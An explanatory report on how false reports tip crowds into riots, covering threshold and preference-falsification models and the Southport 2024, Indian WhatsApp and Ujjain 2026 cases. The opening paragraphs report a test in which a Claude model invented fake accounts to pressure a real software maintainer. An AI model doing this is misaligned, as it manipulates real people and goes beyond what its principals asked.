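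In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The testers set the task, but the model came up with this tactic itself. This suggests that a model may use social pressure on a real person when that seems useful for finishing a job. It does not show that the model had a goal of its own, and a single test cannot show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

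It is also weak evidence about influence over a population. The model was trying to affect one person's decision about one project, where a few accounts might look like a meaningful share of the users. To shift opinion across a country, a system would have to run a very large number of accounts for months, avoid detection, win real followers and compete with everything else people read and hear.

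The test makes it harder to separate Wiener's worry, about people using machines to control others, from Bostrom's, about machines pursuing aims of their own. Someone could ask an agent to get a proposal accepted, and the agent could invent a group of supporters that the person never requested.

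## How one false report can tip a crowd: the threshold model

Some people will join a riot only if enough others have already joined, so a false impression of the crowd's size can lead them to join without changing their opinions. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins.

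A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. Rioting is safer in a large crowd because the police can arrest only some of the people. Someone who is very angry and has little to lose may join early, while a cautious person with a good job may wait until nearly everyone else is rioting. A person with a threshold of 0 will act alone, and Granovetter calls such people instigators.

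### Two nearly identical crowds

Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody follows because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to one. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second. He argues that what a crowd does is a poor guide to what its members wanted.

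Let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. If k people are rioting now, N(k) will be rioting in the next round, so the riot grows as long as N(k) is greater than k. When one person is rioting, the riot grows in the first crowd, where N(1) is 2, but stops in the second, where N(1) is 1.

This can also happen when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. The riot stopped at about six people when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, was just below 12.2, but nearly everyone joined when it was just above that.

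### Adding a false report

In the second crowd, which has one rioter, someone posts a false message that two people are already smashing windows. The two people with threshold 2 believe it and join in. Three people are now actually rioting, so the person with threshold 3 joins, then the person with threshold 4, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

Suppose a correction arrives just after those two have come out. It is accurate, because only one person was rioting when the message appeared. But each of the two can now see two other rioters, the instigator and the other newcomer, which is enough to meet their threshold. To stop the crowd, the correction had to reach them before they set off.

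A false report can also fail by claiming too much. Suppose it claims that 40 people are out, when only 25 people in the crowd have a threshold of 40 or lower. Those 25 come out, and the most cautious of them find fewer people than they expected. If they go home, others may follow. The whole group will stay only if each person finds enough others there to meet their threshold.

Many of the false stories that precede riots lower people's thresholds by making them angry or afraid, without mentioning the size of a crowd. If a story about a murdered child lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1, the second crowd becomes the first, and everyone riots even though nobody has misjudged how many others are rioting. People can check a claim about a crowd by going to look, but not a claim about who committed a murder. A correction may calm the angry person if it arrives while only two people are out.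 Once dozens are out, that person has enough company to stay even if the anger has gone.

Granovetter accepted that great emotional shocks can change thresholds, but he thought people were too quick to assume they had. In his account, even the members of a lynch mob may have kept their usual dispositions and acted differently because of how many others they saw taking part.

### Hidden discontent

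People in a square can see who has joined, but people under a repressive government often cannot tell who else is unhappy. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) used this in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. He argued that people who dislike their government often pretend to support it, which he called preference falsification. They lose some self-respect by pretending, but could lose much more by opposing the government openly. As the opposition seems to grow, opposing the government becomes safer, and at some point each person switches sides.

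The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 is his main example. Sixteen months before the Shah fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. Once some people began to oppose the Shah publicly, others saw how common discontent was and joined them.

In Kuran's model, a revolution depends on how large people expect the opposition to be, so a false belief about its size could start one, but only if enough people are ready to switch sides. In one of his examples, if people believe that more than 20% of the public supports the opposition, everyone eventually supports it. In another, people come to expect 70% support, but only 20% switch, and the movement shrinks back to nothing. A faked opinion poll or many invented supporters could therefore topple one government and have no lasting effect on another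 that looks just as stable.

This theory is hard to test because hidden discontent is, by definition, difficult to observe. Interviewing people after a revolution does not solve the problem, because, as Kuran himself points out, they then have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old government.

### Knowing that others know

People may also need to know what others have heard. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe imagines two colleagues at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to invite them both to get off and have a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. Both may hear the shout and still stay on the bus, because neither knows whether the other heard it.

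It may not be enough for one of them to see the other look up, since the other may not know he was seen. They need common knowledge, which means that each knows about the invitation, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows that he knows, and so on. A protest can have the same problem if everyone wants to go but nobody wants to be one of a few. A thousand people may all stay home if each receives the message privately, but come out if they hear it over a loudspeaker. According to Chwe, this is why censors usually crack down hardest on public communication.

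A field experiment in Mexico supports the idea, though it did not involve protest. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe describes a radio soap opera that had an effect when villagers heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. It seemed to work only when people knew that others had heard it too.

View counts and trending lists on social media show each reader that many others have seen a post, much as a loudspeaker lets each listener know that others heard the same message. Whoever controls those counts and lists can influence what people think their neighbours know, even without writing or changing any posts.

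### When a doubtful rumour mobilises people

*The Power of Whispers* (Chen, Lu and Suen, 2016) shows mathematically that a rumour does not always bring out more people when everyone trusts it. In the paper's model, a government falls if enough citizens revolt, but nobody knows exactly how many that would take. Each citizen has some private evidence of the government's strength. Everyone then hears the same rumour about it, which may come from an informed source or may be noise. Citizens judge the rumour by how well it fits their own evidence, and each tells one other person whether they believe it.

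Joining a revolt has a cost, c, and joining a successful one brings a benefit of 1. Someone who joins therefore gains 1 − c if the government falls and loses c if it survives, while someone who stays home gets nothing. It makes sense to join only if the probability of success is greater than c.

An invented example shows how doubt can help. Suppose c is 0.75, so a woman will join only if she thinks success is more than 75% likely. A report from a trusted but imperfect source leaves her 70% sure. Everyone trusts the source, so she learns nothing new when her neighbour says "I believe it", and she stays at home.

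Suppose instead that she doubts the source, and the same report leaves her only 55% sure that the government is weak enough to fall. This time her neighbour compares the report with his own experience. He says "I believe it" 80% of the time if the government is that weak, and 20% of the time if it is not. If he says it, her confidence rises to 83% and she joins. If he says he doesn't believe it, her confidence drops to 23%. When the government is weak, four in five people in her position hear "I believe it", so the doubted report brings out more people than the trusted one.

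Chen, Lu and Suen find that this happens only when people have fairly good evidence of their own and are neither too ready nor too reluctant to say they believe the rumour. The rumour must also make the government look only moderately weak. An extreme rumour contradicts most people's experience, so they tell one another that they don't believe it, and fewer revolt than if they had never discussed it.

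A completely false story can still fit what people have noticed about a weak government. During the Egyptian uprising of January 2011, a false report spread that President Mubarak's family had fled to London. The opposition said the news marked a new phase in its campaign, and Mubarak lost power the next month. According to HKU Bulletin (2018), a University of Hong Kong magazine, a detail about the family's luggage made the story interesting enough to spread, which mattered more than whether it was true.

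Another of the researchers' examples fits the model less well. In November 1989, a false rumour that police had killed a 19-year-old student brought many hesitant people onto the streets of Czechoslovakia, and the communist government soon collapsed. People could learn little from a student's death about whether the government was weak. The rumour may have worked mainly by making them angry, and the model leaves out anger.

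In the model, censorship can also backfire. If people know that the government blocks every damaging rumour, they infer from silence that it has blocked one. They then respond to the average of all the rumours they might have missed. This helps the government if the blocked rumour was dangerous, but hurts it if the rumour was nearly harmless or too extreme to believe.

Chen, Lu and Suen did not test this theory on data. They assume that every citizen hears the rumour at the same time. In the main version, they also assume that people say honestly whether they believe it, although similar results can hold when people risk punishment for the wrong answer.

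### Evidence from real crowds

Nobody can measure a person's riot threshold in advance. Granovetter acknowledged this and added that a threshold belongs to a particular situation, so how someone behaves in one riot may not predict how they behave in the next. Researchers can work out thresholds afterwards from the order in which people joined, but using those thresholds to explain the same riot would be circular. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why two similar crowds behaved differently than for predicting which crowd will riot.

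Granovetter reported only one test of the model, which used David Dozier's data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to learn how thresholds varied with the women's characteristics, then tried to predict what happened in the other five. The model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but much better when they explained slightly more than half. Some of the characteristics could not have been measured beforehand, so this was not a true forecast.

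The model helps explain why most false stories start nothing. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random from a population with equal numbers of people at every threshold, about half would produce one rioter or none. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) derives a formula for crowds that definitely contain one instigator. With 100 people, there is a 37% chance that nobody follows and only a 1% chance that everybody joins. On average, about 12 people riot.

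Repeated attempts make a riot more likely. In another of Granovetter's examples, each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, so ten incidents have a 65% chance of producing at least one. Someone who can easily produce false stories does not need most of them to work. The 65% figure assumes that the incidents are independent, but people who have heard nine false alarms may ignore the tenth.

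The example of the two crowds probably exaggerates how much depends on one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act before their threshold is reached or fail to act after it is. At one of their settings, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees a single rioter has about a 45% chance each round of joining. The second crowd would then probably riot without a false report, and the report would mainly affect when the riot started. They found that a little randomness made the outcome more predictable, and could even start a riot in a crowd with no instigator. A false report would matter more if the gap in thresholds were too wide for people to join by chance.

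Real protests provide some evidence of thresholds. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of research on behaviour that people adopt only after seeing several others do so, cites a study which found that recruitment to Spain's 2011 protests spread this way on Twitter. But friends often resemble one another, so they may join at about the same time for the same reasons. Granovetter borrows the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in the street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying anyone.

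The Great Fear was a panic that spread through rural France in the summer of 1789. *Epidemiology models explain rumour spreading during France's Great Fear of 1789* (*Nature*, 2025), by the physicist Stefano Zapperi and his colleagues, traces the rumours behind it with methods designed for epidemics. None of those rumours were true, according to OncoLab, the website of some of the researchers. The rumours travelled about 45 km a day along the roads, and 40% of the places they reached were near a postal relay station, according to the press release, *Rumour spreading mapped for French Revolution's Great Fear*. Large towns with higher literacy, incomes and wheat prices were more likely to be affected.

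The researchers conclude that political and economic conditions drove the Great Fear and that it was not simply an emotional outburst. The pattern suggests that conditions mattered, but data on towns cannot show what individuals felt, and people with good reasons to be angry can also panic. The study also does not confirm Granovetter's model, because in an epidemic a single contact can be enough to pass something on.

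A rumour can also be popular among protesters without being the reason they protest. Kwon (2022), in *Rumors that Move People to Action*, surveyed people about the 2019 Hong Kong protests and found that most of the rumours respondents reported were about police injustice and brutality. These rumours were only weakly linked to taking part, except for those about the whereabouts of an individual protester.

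Police, place and organisation can matter more than any story. A large police force makes rioting more dangerous, although Granovetter notes that it may attract people who want a confrontation. Real riots also rarely involve just one crowd in one place. The 1965 riot in Watts, Los Angeles, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. Zapperi told Popular Science that rumours which lead to physical riots still often spread face to face. According to *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, people's expectations about what others would do affected their behaviour in Romania's revolution of December 1989, but the army's decision to abandon the government was critical.

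### What "sparked by" can mean

When a newspaper reports that a false story sparked a riot, it may mean that the story was a necessary trigger, one without which the riot would not have happened. The false report in the second crowd was a trigger of this kind. The best evidence for such a claim would be a similar town where the story never spread and people stayed calm. It also helps to know whether people came out soon after hearing the story, though that alone does not prove that the story brought them out.

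The story may instead have been one of many possible triggers. In Kuran's account, a society full of hidden discontent may erupt after a minor event, and if that event had not occurred, another might have set it off a month later. Czechoslovakia in 1989 looks more like this. The Berlin Wall had fallen eight days before the rumour about the student began, and communist governments were losing power across the region. Earlier near-riots over unrelated events would support this reading.

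Or the story may have been a pretext for people who already wanted to riot. Signs of this include plans that predate the story, targets unrelated to it, and rioters who carry on after learning that it is false. The last sign is weak by itself, because in Granovetter's model people may stay simply because so many others are there.

These differences affect what a correction can achieve. Stopping a necessary trigger prevents the riot, stopping one of many may only delay it, and exposing a pretext may change nothing. The same story can also affect people in one crowd differently. One man may come because he believes it, another because he has long wanted to attack the target, and a third because his friends are already there.

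## Southport, 2024: a false name and the riots that followed

Just before noon on 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. He killed three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, and wounded ten other people. By the next evening, many people had read online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker, but he was born in Wales to a Christian family from Rwanda. That evening a crowd attacked a mosque in the town, and riots then broke out across England and in Belfast.

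### How an invented name spread

People were blaming a migrant online by mid-afternoon, before anyone had posted a name. At 4:49 pm an X user wrote that the suspect was an asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati" who had come to Britain by boat the year before. The user added that there would be trouble if this was true. Nobody has established who invented the name.

Channel3 Now, a website that looked like an American news station, then published an article that gave the name as fact. People could now cite a news report, and the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the claim. Reporters traced the site to a business that made money from clicks, and found no evidence that a government ran it. The site later deleted the article and apologised. Pakistani police arrested a web developer in Lahore over the article, but a court discharged him.

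The platforms' software also recommended the name. According to *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the name appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's suggested searches. TikTok told the MPs that it removed the suggestion the same evening and the search result the next day. It said it would have liked to act faster, but had been concentrating on videos.

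Prominent accounts also spread versions of the story that did not depend on the false name. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, collected 1,060 posts from five of these accounts, including those of the influencer Andrew Tate and of Paul Golding, leader of the far-right party Britain First. One post said that an illegal migrant had "arrived on a boat one month ago".

On the evening of the attack, Merseyside Police contradicted part of the story when they said they had arrested a 17-year-old from a nearby village who was born in Cardiff. On 30 July they said the name on social media was wrong. That evening, soon after a vigil for the girls, several hundred people gathered near the mosque. They threw bricks, set fire to a police van and injured more than 50 officers.

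### Nine days of violence

| Date | On the streets | Official information |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Crowd attacks the Southport mosque | Police say the name is wrong |
| 31 July | Violence in London, Hartlepool, Manchester and Aldershot | |
| 1 August | | Judge allows the media to name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana |
| 2 August | Rioters in Sunderland burn an advice centre | |
| 3–4 August | Riots in Liverpool, Hull, Belfast and elsewhere; crowds attack hotels housing asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth | |
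| 7 August | Most of the riots announced online do not happen; thousands join counter-protests | |

Rioters injured about 300 police officers in more than two dozen towns and cities. By 22 January 2025, police had made 1,804 arrests and prosecutors had charged 1,071 people, according to *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*, a report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. On 10 August, the busiest day, forces deployed 6,675 officers with riot training. Their mobilisation was the largest of its kind since the 2011 English riots.

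Police arrested about one in every 38,000 people in the United Kingdom. Many rioters will have escaped arrest, but even ten times as many people would be a tiny share of the population.

A list of immigration lawyers and advice centres circulated on the messaging service Telegram as targets for the night of 7 August, and shops closed early in many towns. But most of the people who came out that night were opponents of the riots. Courts had already begun to jail rioters, and police were out in large numbers, so joining in had become much riskier than a week earlier.

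### What the impressions figures count

Accounts of the riots include several very large numbers that measure different things. Those below all come from the MPs' report, which took its figures from researchers, campaigners and the press.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 155 million | Impressions on X of false or unfounded claims about the attacker, 29 July to 9 August |
| 31.1 million | Impressions on X of anti-migrant content, same dates |
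| 38.9 million | Advertising impressions on X linked to certain right-wing figures, in the week after the attack |
| 420,000 | Times people saw the false name, across social media |
| 1.7 billion | "Potential reach" of the false name: followers and page likes of the accounts and pages that used it |

An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen. A person who scrolls past ten posts adds ten impressions, wherever they live and whether or not they believe the posts. Marc Owen Jones, a researcher who studies disinformation, produced the first two figures. His total of 155 million is much larger than the 420,000 partly because it includes posts that claimed the attacker was a Muslim or a migrant without naming him.

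The last figure is close to meaningless as a measure of audience. It is about 25 times the population of the United Kingdom, because it counts a person again for every account they follow, and most followers never see a given post. A newspaper that quoted it beside the 155 million would make the story seem ten times as big.

The false claims received 155 million impressions, but police made fewer than 2,000 arrests. Almost no one who saw the claims rioted, and some rioters may have heard the story from a friend or not at all. Nobody has measured how many of those arrested believed it.

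Corrections reached few people. X relies on Community Notes, which users write to add context to a post and which become visible only when enough raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Only one of the 1,060 posts in CCDH's collection displayed a note. The think tank Demos found that only 4.6% of the notes it studied were publicly visible during the riots, according to Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* (2025). Waiting for raters to agree may work well for an old dispute, but it is slow when a crowd is gathering that evening.

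Meta removed about 24,000 posts for breaking its rules on violence and incitement and 12,000 for hate speech. It did not formally declare a crisis until 5 August, a week after the murders. Its Oversight Board later found that it had wrongly left up three posts supporting the riots. CCDH estimated that the right-wing figures in the table could have generated £27,976 a day in advertising revenue. X, Meta and TikTok told the MPs they had not profited from the unrest.

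### Why officials said so little

Two laws limited what the authorities could publish. The MPs' report cites section 49 of the Children and Young Persons Act 1933, which prevented anyone from identifying the suspect because he was under 18. Once police have arrested a suspect of any age, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 forbids publishing anything that creates a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing the trial, even if the publisher meant no harm.

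The second law exists because jurors are supposed to decide a case on the evidence they hear in court. If they have already read that the defendant has a criminal record, a judge may have to delay or abandon the trial. The authorities therefore could not reveal that Rudakubana had a previous conviction, or that people had reported him to Prevent, the government's programme for those at risk of being drawn into terrorism.

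It is much less clear that contempt law stopped them from saying he was not a Muslim. Merseyside Police and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) discussed releasing his religious background because Muslims were facing hate crimes, but decided against it. The Home Affairs Committee, a second group of MPs, criticised the CPS in *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) for giving the police inconsistent advice. The committee found that official silence had left room for false claims to spread, but could not say whether publishing more would have prevented the riots.

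Judge Andrew Menary had made the same argument on 1 August, when he allowed the media to name Rudakubana six days before his eighteenth birthday. He said continued secrecy would let others keep spreading misinformation.

Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, went further in March 2025. He wrote that if the police do not give clear and sober details after such an attack, other people will supply their own, and that near-silence is no longer an option. On the concern about fair trials, he argued that the false claims and talk of a cover-up threatened to prejudice a jury far more than a few undisputed facts about the attacker would have.

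Talk of a cover-up grew in October 2024, when prosecutors added charges of making the poison ricin and possessing an al-Qaeda training manual. Some politicians and commentators accused the government of hiding this to calm the public. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, replied in January 2025 that he had known details as they emerged but could not disclose them. If disclosing them had caused the trial to collapse, he said, the killer could have gone free and the victims' families would have been denied justice.

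Starmer's reply is convincing about the manual, which could easily have influenced a jury, but less so about religion and birthplace, which have no bearing on guilt. No jury heard the case because Rudakubana pleaded guilty, but nobody could have counted on that in August.

Hall's argument also has a limit. Officials did release some information, but people who wanted to believe the asylum story ignored both the statement about Cardiff and the denial of the name. Two of the worst days of rioting came after the court had released the suspect's real identity. An earlier and fuller account might have kept some people away from the mosque on 30 July, but it is less likely to have stopped the crowd that attacked the hotel in Rotherham five days later.

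On 26 May 2025 a man drove into crowds celebrating Liverpool Football Club's league title and injured more than 100 people. Merseyside Police, who had also handled the Southport case, took a very different approach this time. Within about two hours, they announced that they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man from the Liverpool area. No riots followed. Full Fact credits the announcement with helping to stop false stories from spreading, but warns that the approach may not work as well elsewhere.

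That caution is justified because the cases differed in more than the speed of the announcement. The announcement also removed the reason for an anti-migrant protest, the suspect was an adult, and nobody had died. A more informative comparison would be a case in which the police were just as quick to describe a suspect whose background some people already feared.

### Would the riots have happened anyway?

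The first attack was on a mosque, which is good evidence that the false story mattered. The killer had no connection with Islam, so without the story, the murders gave nobody a reason to attack one. The attack came little more than a day after the false name appeared.

It is harder to show that the rest would not have happened without the story. HMICFRS inspectors list serious disorder since 2021 in seven areas, including Merseyside, Leeds, Rotherham and Kent. In February 2023, for example, rioters attacked police outside a hotel housing asylum seekers in Knowsley, less than 20 miles from Southport, after a video appeared to show a man from the hotel propositioning a schoolgirl. Official risk assessments still rated the national threat of disorder as "low", which the inspectors say was wrong.

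The inspectors conclude that no single cause explains the riots, and list poverty, spending cuts, migration policy and falling trust in the police among the causes. They treat the murders as the trigger, "compounded by some of the harmful online reporting that followed". They based this judgement on interviews and documents, and did not try to estimate how much each cause contributed.

The inspectors found no compelling evidence that any group or network had planned and coordinated the violence, although many people had assumed that far-right groups planned it. Most of those who took part lived locally, and many had no earlier convictions for disorder. But ISD (2025), a research organisation that studies extremism, told MPs that people created accounts for the riots with far-right symbols and calls for "mass deportation". Others used closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp to coordinate and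 incite violence.

Later crowds could also copy earlier ones. People in Rotherham had spent five days watching footage of riots in other towns, and had seen that hundreds were willing to fight the police. In Granovetter's model, that could be enough for someone whose threshold was too high for them to act on the story alone. By then the riots themselves were probably drawing people in, whatever had started the first one.

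Interviews with children who took part suggest the same. The Children's Commissioner for England, whose report HMICFRS quotes, found that many described a split-second decision to join in, out of curiosity or excitement. Others wanted to get back at the police for an earlier encounter. The Commissioner said the conversations did not support the common view that online misinformation, racism or right-wing influence had drawn the children in. However, children accounted for only about 8% of arrests, and a child facing punishment has good reason to say they acted out of curiosity rather than racism.

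Andrew Chadwick, a professor of political communication at Loughborough University, regards the false claims as one of several factors. The evidence fits that view better than the idea that a false name alone caused riots across the country. The attack on the mosque might not have happened without the false story, but for much of what followed, the story may have been a pretext or only one of many possible triggers.

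The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was more confident about the role of social media, reporting "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including algorithms that amplified harmful content, played a key part in driving the violence. Most of that evidence concerns how widely the posts spread and how the platforms responded. It does not compare people who saw the posts with people who did not, and the committee asked for more research into how far algorithms spread harm. The X experiment of 2023 did make such a comparison, but it measured opinions over seven weeks, so its results may not apply to a riot, which depends on what a few people do in one night.

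One of the committee's witnesses, Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, warned against blaming the technology alone. He compared X to a carrier pigeon, which nobody would blame for the message it carries. But unlike a pigeon, X's trending list selected messages and showed them to people who had not asked for them.

Generative AI played a small part. The MPs heard that people used it to make misleading content and to boost certain posts, but inventing a name and claiming that the suspect had arrived by boat did not require AI.

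The Belfast riot of June 2026 is another reason to doubt that a false identity was necessary for the Southport riots. A video of a knife attack spread online, and the next night hundreds of people, many of them masked, attacked police and set fire to homes and vehicles. According to Xinhua's *UK regulator warns online platforms to tackle illegal content after Belfast unrest* (2026), the attack in the video was real, and the man charged with attempted murder was a Sudanese national. Northern Ireland has a long history of street violence, so Belfast cannot show what would have happened in Southport. But it does show that the same kind of riot can follow a true report, so prompt and accurate information would not necessarily prevent one.

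No public inquiry has settled the question. The government set one up after the Southport attack, but the inquiry's first report, in April 2026, covers the attack and not the riots. In July 2026 Muslim leaders asked for the inquiry to cover the riots too.

### What changed in the rules

Britain's main law on social media, the Online Safety Act, dates from 2023, but many of its duties did not yet apply in the summer of 2024. They might not have helped much, because they require platforms to deal with illegal content, such as threats and incitement to racial hatred, and false claims are usually legal. Police arrested one X user under the Act's section on false communications but did not have enough evidence for a charge.

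Baroness Jones, the minister responsible for online safety, told MPs that the Act would still have made a "material" difference, because the regulator, Ofcom, could have insisted that platforms take down illegal posts. HMICFRS was more sceptical, because neither Ofcom nor the police can remove posts themselves, and in a fast-moving riot a post may do harm almost as soon as it appears.

Ofcom responded mainly by writing rules for emergencies. Its *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published on 9 June, the day the Belfast riots began, defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety in the UK. The situation must also be highly likely to have caused, or to have resulted from, a significant increase in certain illegal content or content harmful to children. The threat can be local, and the event behind it can happen abroad.

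Under the new measures, a platform should have a written plan for recognising and responding to such a crisis. When one occurs or seems likely, the company should activate a response team as soon as it reasonably can, and afterwards record its main decisions and how well the plan worked. This applies to large services with at least a medium risk of content such as hate, threats or terrorism, and to services of any size where the risk is high. The large services should also give the police a direct way to contact them during the crisis.

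Ofcom submitted the measures to the government, which laid them before Parliament in June. According to Ofcom's *Draft amendments no 2 to the illegal content codes of practice*, either House has 40 days to reject them, and if neither does, they take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. Companies that follow the measures count as complying with their legal duties, but they can also meet those duties in another way.

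A platform with such a plan might have acted sooner in 2024 against calls to burn down hotels. But the plan would not have required it to take the false name off a trending list, because the name was not illegal. Full Fact had pointed out this gap while Ofcom was still consulting, and wanted Ofcom to coordinate platforms, officials and other trusted organisations against false stories as well. Similarly, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had wanted platforms to make posts less visible, without deleting them, once fact-checkers had found them false. *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the MPs repeated their calls for reform in May 2026 and the government resisted.

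One argument against a rule that slows every unverified claim is that it would also slow true ones. Fact-checking had limits too, since no fact-checker outside the investigation could have known the suspect's real name on 29 July 2024. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom on misinformation, wrote in October that overreacting may be a greater threat than misinformation itself. It prefers to target specific harms, such as fraud and foreign interference.

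In August 2025, new national guidance encouraged police forces to consider releasing the nationality and ethnicity of suspects charged in high-profile cases, partly to counter false rumours. This guidance would not have helped on the first evening in Southport, because prosecutors did not charge Rudakubana until three days after the attack. The government also accepted that social media had put the usual principles for communicating after an attack "under strain", according to The Independent, and asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to review the contempt rules.

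## India, 2018 and 2026: kidnapping rumours and pictures of a mosque

The rioters in Southport acted on a false story about a real crime, but in India in 2017 and 2018, mobs killed people over rumours of kidnappings that had not happened. In September 2026, a crowd fought police in Ujjain, and the police blamed false posts and AI-made images about a mosque. But workers really were taking down part of that mosque, so the posts cannot fully explain the clash.

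### A rumour with nothing behind it

The kidnapping messages spread mainly on WhatsApp, which had more than 200 million users in India. They warned parents that gangs had come to the area to steal children, sometimes for their organs. One popular video showed two men on a motorcycle snatching a boy from the street. It came from a Pakistani child-safety film, but someone had cut the ending, in which the men bring the boy back.

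IndiaSpend, a data journalism site, searched news reports and counted 33 people killed in 69 mob attacks between January 2017 and 5 July 2018. It found only one earlier attack, in 2012. The true toll may be higher, because the government kept no separate count of lynchings and the press may have missed some.

Mohammad Azam, a 32-year-old software engineer from Hyderabad, died about a week after that count ended. The BBC reconstructed the killing in *How WhatsApp helped turn an Indian village into a lynch mob* (2018). On 13 July, Azam and some friends, one of them from Qatar, were visiting a rural part of Karnataka state. When they stopped on the way, one of them offered chocolates to some schoolchildren. Local people accused them of being kidnappers, and the men drove off. Someone sent a video of them to a WhatsApp group in Murki, a village further along the road, and people there blocked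 the road. The car went into a ditch, and a crowd beat the men while a few police officers tried to stop the attack. Azam died, and others were badly hurt.

Most of the crowd in Murki had not seen the men meet the children. People they knew had sent them a video, and then a car full of strangers sped towards them. Without the rumour, nobody would have had a reason to attack Azam.

### Why corrections struggled

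On a public platform, a fact-checker can find a false post and reply to it. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, so even the company cannot see which stories are spreading. People usually get a forwarded message from a relative or neighbour, with no sign of who wrote it. A correction has to pass through the same private groups, and people have less reason to forward a message saying that nothing is happening.

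In the north-eastern state of Tripura, the authorities also hired Sukanta Chakraborty to travel around villages with a loudspeaker and tell people that the rumours were false. On 28 June 2018 a mob mistook him for a kidnapper and killed him.

In July 2018 WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages and said it would let Indian users forward a message to only five chats at a time, down from about 250. A group could have up to 256 members, so the most people one user could reach in a single step fell from about 64,000 to about 1,280. WhatsApp extended the limit to the rest of the world in January 2019 and later reported that it had reduced forwarding by 25%.

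In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues used data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia to simulate the forwarding limit, modelling messages as if they spread like an infection. They found that the limit could slow a message considerably but would not stop a highly viral one. A delay is useful if it gives police time to respond, but it would not have saved Azam, because the video needed to reach only one group.

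Nobody has shown how many killings the limit prevented, if any. Police were also making arrests and running awareness campaigns at the time. In August 2019, a year after the limit took effect in India, kidnapping rumours set off a new wave of attacks in the north of the country.

For *WhatsApp Vigilantes* (2019), a study that WhatsApp funded, Shakuntala Banaji and Ram Bhat of the London School of Economics held focus groups in four Indian states to study people's motives. They concluded that prejudice mattered more than an inability to recognise false messages. Many people passed on stories that fitted what they already believed about Muslims, lower castes or outsiders. But the focus groups consisted of ordinary users, so they are better evidence of why the messages spread than of why a particular crowd killed someone. Fear for children also had some basis, since official figures record tens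 of thousands of child kidnappings in India each year.

### A mosque in the way of a road

Ujjain, in the state of Madhya Pradesh, expects huge crowds in 2028 for the Simhastha, a Hindu festival, and is widening a road near its main temple. IANS's *MP* (2026), a news agency report, gives the district administration's count of 323 affected structures, including 15 religious sites, 12 of which the city had already removed. Another of the 15 was the Shahi Masjid, a mosque built in 1390 according to ummid.com's *Protests against demolition of Ujjain's Shahi Masjid intensify* (2026).

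On 9 September 2026, the state's High Court dismissed two petitions against demolishing part of the mosque. According to The New Indian Express' *MP High Court allows partial demolition of Shahi Masjid in Ujjain* (2026), the judge cited public safety and the needs of the festival crowds. He found that the city had followed the law and rejected the complaint that it was treating the mosque differently from other buildings. The mosque's side appealed.

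Accounts differ on how much of the building was affected. The administration described a section nine feet by four, or 36 square feet. *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Minar Removal* (Batta, 2026) gives 160 square feet, including a minaret and a prayer room. The mosque committee's lawyer told IANS that the city had first wanted to take 9.5 feet and had settled for three feet.

Large protests began on Saturday 26 September. The next day the state's chief minister had part of his own house removed, and people took this as a sign that the mosque would be next. Thousands gathered at the mosque, according to Free Press Journal's *MP's Ujjain Shahi Masjid Removal Sees Stone-Pelting, Tear Gas* (2026). They stayed peaceful and formed a human chain to let a Hindu procession through. Around midnight the city brought in excavators and dumper trucks, and at about 1 am the administration imposed emergency restrictions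 in the area. At about 4 am, the two sides agreed that the Muslim community would itself take down the affected part of the mosque. The protesters went home and the city reportedly withdrew the machines, according to The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026).

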